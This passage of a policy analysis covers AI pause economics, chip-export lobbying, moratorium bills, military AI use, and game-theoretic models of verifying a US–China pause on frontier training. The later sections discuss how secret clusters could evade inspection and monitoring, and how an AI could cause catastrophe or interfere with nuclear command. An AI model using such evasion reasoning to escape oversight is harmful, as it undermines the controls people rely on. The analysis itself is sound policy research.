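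Much larger gains from AI could change this calculation. In an earlier paper, Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked how long a society should run an AI that raises growth but might kill everyone. In the simplest version, people should stop when:

Value of a year of life ÷ annual consumption = growth rate ÷ annual risk

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a 1% annual risk of extinction. Growth divided by risk is 10, so it makes sense to continue until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. Today it is worth about six times. With logarithmic utility, a common assumption under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the value of a year of life reaches ten times consumption after 40 years. By then, consumption has grown about 55-fold, and people have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, the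 threshold falls to five times, which is below today's value, so they should never start.

People who gain less from extra wealth would accept less risk. The model also leaves out ordinary growth, which would continue without AI and makes the gamble less attractive. An extension assumes 2% ordinary growth, 30% growth from AI, and a six-month pause that reduces the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improves welfare only if the value of extra wealth falls slowly as people get richer, and either people care strongly about the future or the pause reduces the risk to 0.9%.

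Gilson (2024), in *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, reports that the more cautious people in Jones's model would accept a 25% risk of extinction, instead of 4%, if AI also halved mortality, because they value extra years of life far more than another increase in income.

### The human cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) starts from the fact that 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, delaying it would lead to deaths as well as economic losses.

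In the middle case, a two-year moratorium delays AI's contribution by 80% of two years, or about 19 months. About 100 million people die in that time, which is 1.2% of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved them all, the moratorium would have to reduce the risk of human extinction by 1.2 percentage points to save as many lives as the delay would lose. That is three times the largest reduction in the table above. The actual number of avoidable deaths would be smaller, because new treatments take time to test and distribute.

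Bostrom's simplest model compares life expectancy with and without superintelligence. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the mortality rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching superintelligence immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, it would hold only for risks below one in three.

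Bostrom does not recommend accepting a risk as high as the 97% limit. Just below it, almost everyone would probably die immediately, and a small chance of extremely long lives would keep the average lifespan up. His later models allow for people who wouldn't gamble their remaining years this way, and for safety research that reduces the danger over time.

Waiting makes sense as long as the risk of catastrophe falls faster than people die. For example, if the initial risk is 20% and falls by a fifth each year, the best delay in the basic version of the model is about three years. If safety progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, so an earlier launch is better unless the risk is so high that nobody should launch at all. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because the danger soon becomes small.

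Haggstrom sees Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and considers that position abhorrent. Bostrom counts only people alive today. Including the future generations that extinction would prevent would justify much longer delays. The best date for superintelligence also differs among living people, because those who are old or seriously ill have more reason to want it soon than healthy young people, who can wait.

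For many of the risk levels Bostrom tests, the best strategy is to develop highly capable AI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. Safety should improve fastest during that pause because researchers can study the actual AI instead of guessing how it will behave. If AI added 1.5 points to annual growth, a six-month halt with s = 80% would cost $180 billion a year by the end of the halt, a quarter of the figure for a two-year halt. AI would probably add more to growth once it was highly capable, and at 4 points the six-month halt would cost $480 billion a year.

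## Which companies and voters would support or resist each policy

A moratorium costs the United States 40 times as much as a chip export restriction in the previous section's middle case, but the more expensive policy doesn't necessarily meet more resistance. In one 2026 poll, two-thirds of American voters supported a temporary pause in advanced AI development, while some of the country's largest companies have fought over chip exports for more than a year.

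### Who bears the cost

In his classic 1965 account, the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group whose members each have a lot to lose will organise, because each member's own benefit can justify the effort. When members of a large group each lose a little, most of them leave the work to others, even if their combined loss is bigger.

The annual cost in the middle case, divided among 340 million Americans, is about $53 a person for an export restriction, $265 for licensing and $2,100 for a moratorium. Even $2,100 would be hard to notice, because most of it is income from AI that people would never receive. Nvidia, by contrast, knows which orders it has lost. Its licensed sales to China brought in about $1.75 billion of gross profit last quarter, or $19 million a day. Its federal lobbying budget for 2025 was $6 million, about eight hours of that profit. Assuming nobody else would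 have bought the chips, that budget would pay for itself if it raised the chance of keeping one quarter's Chinese sales by half a percentage point.

| | Export restriction | Cluster licensing | General moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers | Lose Chinese customers | Lose orders if the regulator caps clusters | Lose most of their expected growth |
| Cloud companies | Get chips sooner at home, lose Chinese tenants abroad | Pay for delays, but earn more from scarce capacity | Keep serving existing models, but may not collect on large contracts |
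| Leading developers | Get more chips and face weaker Chinese competitors | Pay for compliance, but face fewer newcomers | Can't sell better models, but can't fall behind either |
| Smaller and open-weight developers | Notice little, unless they build on Chinese models | Need no licence below the threshold, struggle to cross it | Catch up if only frontier training stops, stall under a low cap |
| Investors | Lose on chip shares | Gain if their companies already hold permits | Lose heavily |
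| Workers | Lose some jobs in the chip industry | Notice little | Face slower automation, but lose construction jobs |
| Residents near data centres | Notice little | See fewer very large sites | Benefit only if construction stops too |

Chip sellers lose under all three policies, while leading developers can gain from an export restriction and perhaps from licensing. The AI industry is therefore unlikely to take a united position unless a government seriously proposes a moratorium, and even then some developers might support a moratorium that also stopped their competitors.

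### Nvidia's campaign for sales to China

Nvidia spent $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024, $6 million in 2025 and slightly more in the first nine months of 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also made the case in person, attending an April 2025 dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's club, that cost $1 million a head. The White House then paused its planned restrictions on the H20 chip, according to two sources cited by Feng and Allyn (2025).

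That success was brief, because the administration blocked the H20 later the same month. In July Huang met Trump, and NVIDIA announced that it was applying to sell the chip again. The timing alone doesn't prove that Huang changed Trump's mind, but *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) also attributes the reversal to months of pressure from him.

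The next fight was in Congress, over the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The bill divided Nvidia from its own customers. Microsoft and Anthropic supported it, and officials at Amazon's cloud business privately told Senate staff they did too, while Meta and Google took no position (Business Recorder summarises the report). According to investingLive (2025), the supporters also liked a clause that let "trusted entities" export chips without a government licence, which would have made it easier for them to equip data centres abroad.

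Nvidia replied that American customers weren't short of chips. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the act would also restrict older chips that posed no threat to national security. Huang lobbied senators in early December, and Senator Elizabeth Warren said he should testify in public instead of meeting senators privately (The National (2025)). Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reports that lawmakers left the act out of the annual defence bill. Within days, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200.

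Money can't fully explain this result, since Microsoft and Amazon were on the losing side. The White House sided with Nvidia and lobbied against the bill. Nvidia also had more at stake than its customers, who would have gained only priority in buying chips.

Bloomfield and Gordon argue that the government finds it hard to resist chip companies partly because its importance as a funder and customer has declined over decades. In 1960 it paid for 65% of American research and development, and for the first four years of semiconductor production, NASA and the Defense Department were the only buyers. Companies had little reason to anger their main customer over sales to the Soviet Union. By 2024 the government's share of research spending had fallen to 19%. Its purchases make up less than 1% of sales at companies such as Micron and Qualcomm, while Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at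 Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022.

### The Treasury, the Commerce Department and the November rule

The Commerce Department issues export controls, so its reluctance alone held up a new rule that other departments wanted. In early 2025 it promised to replace the Biden administration's worldwide licensing rule, but it did not act until November 2026. Meanwhile, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*.

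Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list. American authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department had the final decision. The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) also cites a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on chip sales.

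Trump explained the delay differently, saying that acting earlier could have caused "a blow-up with China" and that he understood both sides, Hindustan Times reports. Diplomatic concerns may therefore have delayed the rule as much as Nvidia's interests did.

Huang resigned on 12 November amid scrutiny of Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed. His resignation allowed the government to release its rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies four days later. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

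Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days later, after Trump appealed directly to its board (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But the pressure for controls continued, now in Congress, where members of both parties are sponsoring three bills.

- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips, to make smuggling harder.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to block certain export licences.
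- The MATCH Act would push American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, asked Congress in September to drop all three bills. Anthropic supports the bills and left the association over its opposition to them, according to Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026). Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers, so the bills fit its commercial interests as well as its stated security concerns.

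Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed agreed to include them in the annual defence package. They aren't law yet, but Congress has passed that package every year for half a century. The scandal probably helped, though a House committee had already approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

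Nvidia did best when a few officials could decide out of public view. It would find laws harder to undo, because it would need a majority in Congress instead of one sympathetic department. But the AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, would still leave the president in a strong position. Congress would have 30 days to block a licence by enacting a joint resolution, which the president could veto.

### Repaying chipmakers through tax credits

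Bloomfield and Gordon propose that Congress make strict controls last by giving tax credits to the industries that lose foreign sales. The credits would cover part of the losses, so companies would have less reason to lobby against the rules and could keep investing in research.

One objection is that chipmakers already sell everything they can produce, so losing China only lowers their prices. Bloomfield and Gordon accept this for the short run, but reply that companies plan research years ahead and that a larger expected market leads the most productive ones to invest more. This is a reasonable case for having a credit ready before demand falls, but a weaker case for paying Nvidia now, while other customers are waiting for its chips.

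The other objection is that some of the world's richest companies would receive public money for obeying the law. Bloomfield and Gordon think this objection has some merit, but say well-designed credits can raise research spending without simply adding to profits.

That design weakens their political argument. Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of revenue a year. If nobody else bought the chips, the lost sales would have paid for $8 billion to $11 billion of research, at the chip industry's usual rate of 17.7% of revenue. A credit of that size might protect innovation. But Nvidia would lose $32 billion to $45 billion of gross profit, so its shareholders would still bear most of the loss.

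Partial compensation would leave companies with a strong financial reason to lobby. Even if the government repaid 80% of a $32 billion loss, the remaining $6.4 billion would be about a thousand times Nvidia's lobbying budget for 2025. Full compensation would remove that reason, but it might cost more than Congress would keep paying. Companies could also exaggerate their losses, because nobody can observe what they would have sold without the rule. Huang also wants Chinese developers to keep building on American chips, which a tax credit wouldn't achieve.

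Credits would probably make export controls somewhat more durable by reducing opposition, especially among smaller suppliers, which have struggled to replace lost Chinese customers. Credits are unlikely to end Nvidia's opposition.

### Does licensing protect the largest developers?

Critics of licensing argue that it would mainly benefit the leading developers, because they can bear the fixed costs more easily and may receive valuable permits free. Open-weight developers also worry that a regulator could require them to control how customers use their models, which is impossible once anyone can download the models.

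The developers usually reply that a high threshold protects small companies. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing to the Senate in May 2023, he said that it shouldn't slow down start-ups or open-source projects. A threshold of 100,000 chips would exempt nearly all of them, but not a company big enough to challenge the leaders. Auctioning permits and setting a deadline for decisions would help such a company more.

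The "trusted entities" clause in the GAIN AI Act supports the critics' claim that licensing is mainly a way to protect incumbents, since large companies backed a rule with an exemption for companies like themselves. Axios also reports that Anthropic was the only major company that didn't directly sign a letter supporting open-weight models. But if the claim were right, the leading developers should all want stricter rules, and instead they funded opposite sides in the 2026 midterm elections.

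| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Anthropic, and its co-founder Dario Amodei | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Aim | Stricter regulation of AI | Light federal regulation |
| Spending | over $63 million | at least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's higher success rate isn't good evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its most direct contest with Public First was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost.

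Neither group campaigned mainly over cluster licences. A central dispute was whether one federal law should override state AI laws, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised at the White House that their companies would regulate themselves through internal controls and outside audits, a much weaker measure than licensing. Trump called the deal "morally binding".

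### What the money bought

According to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. Infobae gets $5.8 million by adding the companies' own totals, which use different accounting rules. Meta alone spent $5.9 million (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). These sums cover both sides of some disputes. For example, Anthropic lobbied on the AI OVERWATCH Act, which it supports and Nvidia's trade association opposes.

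Campaign spending was much larger. Elon Musk gave more than $445 million, mostly to help Republicans. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Some of that money went to Leading the Future, so adding these donations to the group's own spending would count some of it twice.

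Political donations didn't prevent heavy Republican losses. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Miller and colleagues describe Democrats who won in Texas, Ohio and Wisconsin after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres. Many other issues affected those elections, but donors could at least see that money hadn't made the AI industry popular. Lobbyists can more easily change a technical clause that few voters know about.

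### The data-centre votes of 3 November

Residents near a planned data centre are one of the few groups besides companies that know exactly what they stand to lose. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided about 40 local measures on data centres, though counts differ slightly between trackers. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts 41, of which at least 33 went against the industry. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

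Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters overall rejected data-centre development, even though technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by roughly 100 to 1. Ohio cities approved 21 restrictions, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

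The votes have so far removed little computing power. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that local governments have enacted more than 300 bans, but that these have delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that companies expect to open by 2027. A developer that one town turns away can build in another, although this gets harder as more towns refuse. UA.News' *Sanders calls for US moratorium on data centers* reports that investors took the risk seriously enough to sell AI shares after the elections.

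### Opposing a data centre and supporting a halt

Voters' objections to data centres were mostly about higher electricity bills, water use and pollution. A halt to frontier training wouldn't solve those problems, because companies would keep building data centres to run existing models. Moving a data centre to another state would solve them for one town without slowing AI. Someone can therefore vote against a nearby data centre while using a chatbot every day and wanting better ones.

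Many Americans worry about AI itself. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast" (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and most said the same about economic growth, which a long moratorium would reduce. A September poll found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*).

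The best result for a moratorium came from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. It asked likely voters about a temporary pause in advanced AI until the government sets safety rules, together with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% were in favour, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% were against. Because the question combined two policies, it doesn't show how many people wanted each. Support might fall if opponents spent heavily on telling voters that a two-year halt could cost $2,100 per person per year.

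Polls are less informative about licensing large clusters. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 79% of voters put safety ahead of innovation (Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*). That suggests voters would accept licensing, but few probably have a view on how large a cluster should be before it needs a licence. Companies would probably have more influence over that threshold, which determines most of the cost.

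### The moratorium bills

Data for Progress tested a proposal that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 23 September 2026. It would start as a moratorium, halting development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. It would then become a licensing system, in which developers would need federal approval to deploy such systems. The proposal would also permanently ban superintelligence, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the proposal, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress.

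Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have separately proposed a national moratorium on data centres, an idea with some appeal in both parties. After the midterms, the Republican Senator Josh Hawley urged his colleagues to act on a data-centre moratorium before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Congress has passed neither a data-centre moratorium nor a general moratorium on AI development. Sanders was still asking it to act on 2 December, when he called AI a national emergency in a speech (The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*).

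The new Democratic majorities make either moratorium more likely to become law, but still unlikely. Trump opposes slowing AI down and would probably veto both. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democrats are also divided, and most of those in Congress had not backed a data-centre moratorium before the elections.

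States can act sooner. New York's governor has announced a one-year moratorium on data centres, and the incoming governor of Texas wants to halt new projects until the state has better safeguards for residents. If many large states did the same, they could slow the growth of American computing power without any legislature voting to halt AI. Chip sellers and cloud companies would then bear much of the cost of a moratorium, while developers could keep training more capable models in their existing data centres.

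## How military rivalry changes what is feasible

A government could overcome every company's objections and still refuse to halt AI development, because its armed forces want better AI and expect their rivals to get it. The same concern makes export restrictions attractive to that government, since they reduce its rivals' access to compute rather than its own.

### What armed forces want from AI

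Armed forces mainly want speed. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, they struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses satellite images and other intelligence and had Anthropic's Claude built into it. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the system proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates, ranked them by importance and later assessed the results of the strikes. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the system also recommends weapons, taking stock levels into account. By May 2025, more than 20,000 military personnel were using Maven.

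Faster targeting hasn't won the war with Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that strikes hit 13,000 targets within a month, but that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

Such doubts have not changed official policy. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), formerly the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy by its secretary, Pete Hegseth. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes him as writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply drones and robots across the armed forces. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone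 capabilities* (2026) reports that he credited cheap compute, among other things, with making precise strikes affordable, and cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has also sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

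Armed forces also come to depend on particular models. Hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump barred government agencies from using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute over mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The military had six months to remove Claude and kept using it during that time. According to a source cited by Anews, the administration was prepared to use its legal powers to keep the model until it had a replacement if Anthropic cut off access.

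### Why the three policies look so different to a general

An export restriction reduces a rival's compute without reducing the compute available to a country's own forces, so the military has little reason to oppose chip controls unless retaliation cuts off minerals it needs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that a technological lead is the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

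Armed forces could tolerate cluster licensing if it exempted defence work. The Pentagon is already trying to remove much smaller obstacles to AI development. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* describes plans for computing power on military bases and a team with authority to waive any requirement not set by statute. That team couldn't waive a licensing law passed by Congress, so the law itself would have to include the exemption.

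The military exemption would be difficult to limit. Exempting only military-owned clusters would not protect the military's supply of models, because it uses Claude, which a commercial company trained. Exempting defence suppliers as well could free several of the largest developers from the law, which would then apply mainly to their smaller competitors.

A moratorium on training would leave Maven and its present models running. The military objection is that a rival might train a better model while the United States paused. How serious this is depends on how long a leader can pause before a rival overtakes it, and on whether it would detect a secret project in time.

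### How long a leader can afford to stop

Gan estimates both in a model from November 2026. It has one leader and one follower, which starts six months behind. The follower progresses in two ways:

Follower's monthly progress = its own research + 10.6% of the gap to the leader

The second term is diffusion, which is what the follower learns from the leader's work, for example by reading its research or distilling its models. At the start, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it each month and slows down. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead.

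In a simpler version of the model that leaves out the acceleration of research, the follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and takes another six months to close the remaining 31%.

Gan calculated the 81%, rather than measuring it, as the amount of diffusion that would make both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time true. Both of those inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments. In the simpler version, a four-month lead with the same catch-up time implies 94% diffusion, and an eight-month lead implies 58%.

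A leader that slows down instead of stopping can keep its lead as long as its research is at least as fast as the follower's own, which runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the leader could stay ahead by spending 0.86% of its compute on research, compared with 50% at full speed. By the end, however, it would have almost no time to react to a surprise.

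### When both sides stop

A pause by both countries could last longer than 12 months, because neither would be catching up with the other. But each would be tempted to continue developing AI in secret. Gan makes a four-step argument about whether they could prevent this.

1. **The time to respond shrinks.** Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more compute. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.
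2. **Cheating pays if nobody notices.** Gan gives each country a score of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A successful secret breakout is worth 3.2. If the other country discovers it in time, that country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1.0.
3. **Monitoring can remove the temptation.** A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the score for complying. As the time to respond shrinks, keeping that chance at 32% takes more monitoring.
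4. **Monitoring must be worth its price.** Each country gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, and won't pay more than that for monitoring. The necessary monitoring costs 0.86 at the start. It reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the time to respond has fallen to 6.9 months.

After month 18.9, at least one country would rather race than pay for the monitoring, though this date is very sensitive to the assumptions.

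| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Central case | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes two months after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

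Safety research raises the value of cooperating by making the paused world less dangerous. With half-price monitoring, month 31.8 is when the 36-month pause becomes too close to its end for a breakout to succeed before the leader restarts, not when cooperation breaks down.

These dates come from illustrative inputs, not from measurements of the United States and China. Gan chose the values of survival and strategic control without evidence to guide them, and the monitoring cost is a chosen number too. The game's risks of catastrophe are also much lower than those in the AI Futures Project's scenario. If the game uses that scenario's 75% risk at full speed, cooperation is supportable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting would be so dangerous that the leader's threat to answer a breakout isn't credible. With a 25% risk, cooperation is worth less and, at the original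 monitoring cost, is supportable for only a few days.

The response time shrinks because compute grows, so this result is more robust than any of the dates. The pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would last five years, about three times as long as cooperation lasts in the central case. Governments could keep the response time from shrinking by also halting the growth of compute, at a higher cost to customers.

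The model also assumes that being overtaken for a short time is a disaster. In Gan's calculations, a follower that cheats from the start of the pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts and still reaches the final level of capability first. A commercial developer might accept being overtaken briefly, but a government would find it harder to accept if its rival could use a few months' lead to break into its networks or disable its weapons.

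### How one country's caution can raise everyone's risk

A country that develops AI more cautiously can reduce the risk from its own AI but increase the risk to the world if a rival is racing behind it. Gan tests a rule that slows a leader's development whenever the monthly risk of catastrophe reaches a ceiling. If the leader is alone, the rule lowers the total risk from 75% to 65%. If a follower is racing behind it, the rule raises the world's risk from 80% to 97%. A second rule, which makes researchers use older AI models in their work, lowers the leader's own risk to 68% but raises the world's to 87%.

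Both rules cause most of their delay late in development, when AI is most capable and each month carries the most risk. The follower has no such rule and catches up during the delay, so the world has two dangerous projects instead of one.

The leader can avoid this by delaying at a different time. If it stops for 12 months at the start and does safety research, the world's risk falls to 29%. If it spends 5% of its compute on development and 25% on safety throughout, the risk is 41%.

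All these figures except the leader's own risk assume that the danger ends once either country reaches the final level of capability, for example because the winner can stop the other country's AI from causing harm. If both countries continue to that level, a 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces the risk only from 99%, as in a full race, to 94%.

A licensing regulator that refused every model above a fixed level of risk would be applying something close to Gan's ceiling, and would cause the longest delays just before the most important models. If a rival was racing, a licence that required more safety work from the beginning would be better, even if it cost more in the early years.

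### What verification would involve

Verifying a pause would start with each country declaring its compute. Under Plan A, inspectors would then count the chips, audit the data centres and make sure developers trained models only in audited clusters.

**Counting chips** is the easiest part, since few factories make them. But even the 1.5% of chips that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to miss could matter. In Gan's central case, the follower's own research is as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7% of its compute. A hidden cluster of about that size could therefore do as much research as the follower, if its researchers were as good as the leader's. That would be enough to keep advancing slowly towards a frozen frontier.

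Inspectors would visit sites to confirm that the declared chips are there and that nobody has added others. They would have to return regularly because companies keep replacing equipment.

**Checking how chips are used** is harder than counting them. The same chips can answer customers' questions one day and train a model the next, so a correct count doesn't prove that a country is complying. Inspectors would need reliable records of what the chips were computing. An agreement with a low limit on training, such as the one MIRI drafted, would require such records from far more sites than one covering only the largest clusters.

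Inspectors would also have to work quickly. An American assessment of START, the nuclear treaty between Washington and Moscow, distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered and having countermeasures ready in time. In Gan's central case, inspectors who take ten months to discover a violation would be quick enough at the start of the pause. A year later, they would be too late, because the follower could catch up in 8.6 months.

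Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, about 1% of the $720 billion that a two-year moratorium costs in the middle case. The relative cost is much higher in Gan's game, where monitoring takes up 57% of each country's gain from cooperation at the start. But this percentage follows from the cost Gan chose, and Gan doesn't convert it into dollars.

### The security objection to openness

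Governments may object more to what inspectors would learn than to the expense of inspections. Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan cites this argument but does not count the loss of security in the cost of monitoring. The agreement could therefore fail sooner than the table indicates.

Inspection is particularly difficult for AI because military and civilian users need the same chips. An inspector who learned where a rival's largest clusters were and what they were used for would also have a list of targets for sabotage or espionage. The Pentagon's Maven system processes classified intelligence, and Hegseth wants more computing power on military bases. An agreement that exempted those bases would leave an obvious place for a secret project, but one that covered them would require the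 United States and China to admit each other's inspectors.

Hardware that reported only the size of a training run would reveal less than a visit from inspectors. Each government would still need to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the hardware and that it didn't secretly report anything else.

### Lessons from nuclear weapons and the ozone layer

Rivals have nevertheless made agreements they could check. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their nuclear arsenals, and nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

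| | Nuclear arms control | Montreal Protocol | Halt to frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments must check | Missiles, bombers and submarines | Production and trade of certain chemicals | Chips and what they are computing |
| What a small violation could gain | Little, because both sides keep large arsenals | Some illegal sales | Possibly the technological lead |
| What compliance costs | Weapons with no civilian use | Switching to other chemicals | Much of AI's future contribution to growth |
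| Who must take part at first | Two powers | Most producing countries | The two leading AI powers |

Nuclear arms control is the closer comparison in its stakes, because the United States and the Soviet Union each feared destruction and feared that the other would cheat. Encouragingly, they could begin without waiting for other countries. But a hidden cluster could help its owner develop better AI, unlike a hidden missile, which didn't help its owner build better missiles faster. Arms limits also left both countries able to deter an attack, so neither had to detect every violation.

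The Montreal Protocol encouraged countries to join by restricting trade in the banned chemicals with those that stayed out. Chip exporters could similarly sell advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections. The economic sacrifice would be much larger, though, because companies found substitutes for the chemicals and nobody has a substitute for more capable AI.

Experience with nuclear weapons doesn't make new agreements easy. When Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

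### US–China talks after the Shenzhen meeting

The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI but have not announced any limit on its development. At a Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House promised another exchange by November.

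Such a channel would have an obvious military use. If an AI agent interfered with a country's nuclear command network, that country's government might have minutes to decide whether it was under attack. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* describes proposals by American and Chinese experts for a hotline, red lines around nuclear systems and human control over serious cyberattacks.

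Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI shouldn't launch major military action by itself. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general, reporting that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

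TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would check compliance or what counts as a major action. The word "major" could exclude most drones. The understanding also places few limits on either army, since both can keep improving their AI as long as a person approves the important decisions. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition.

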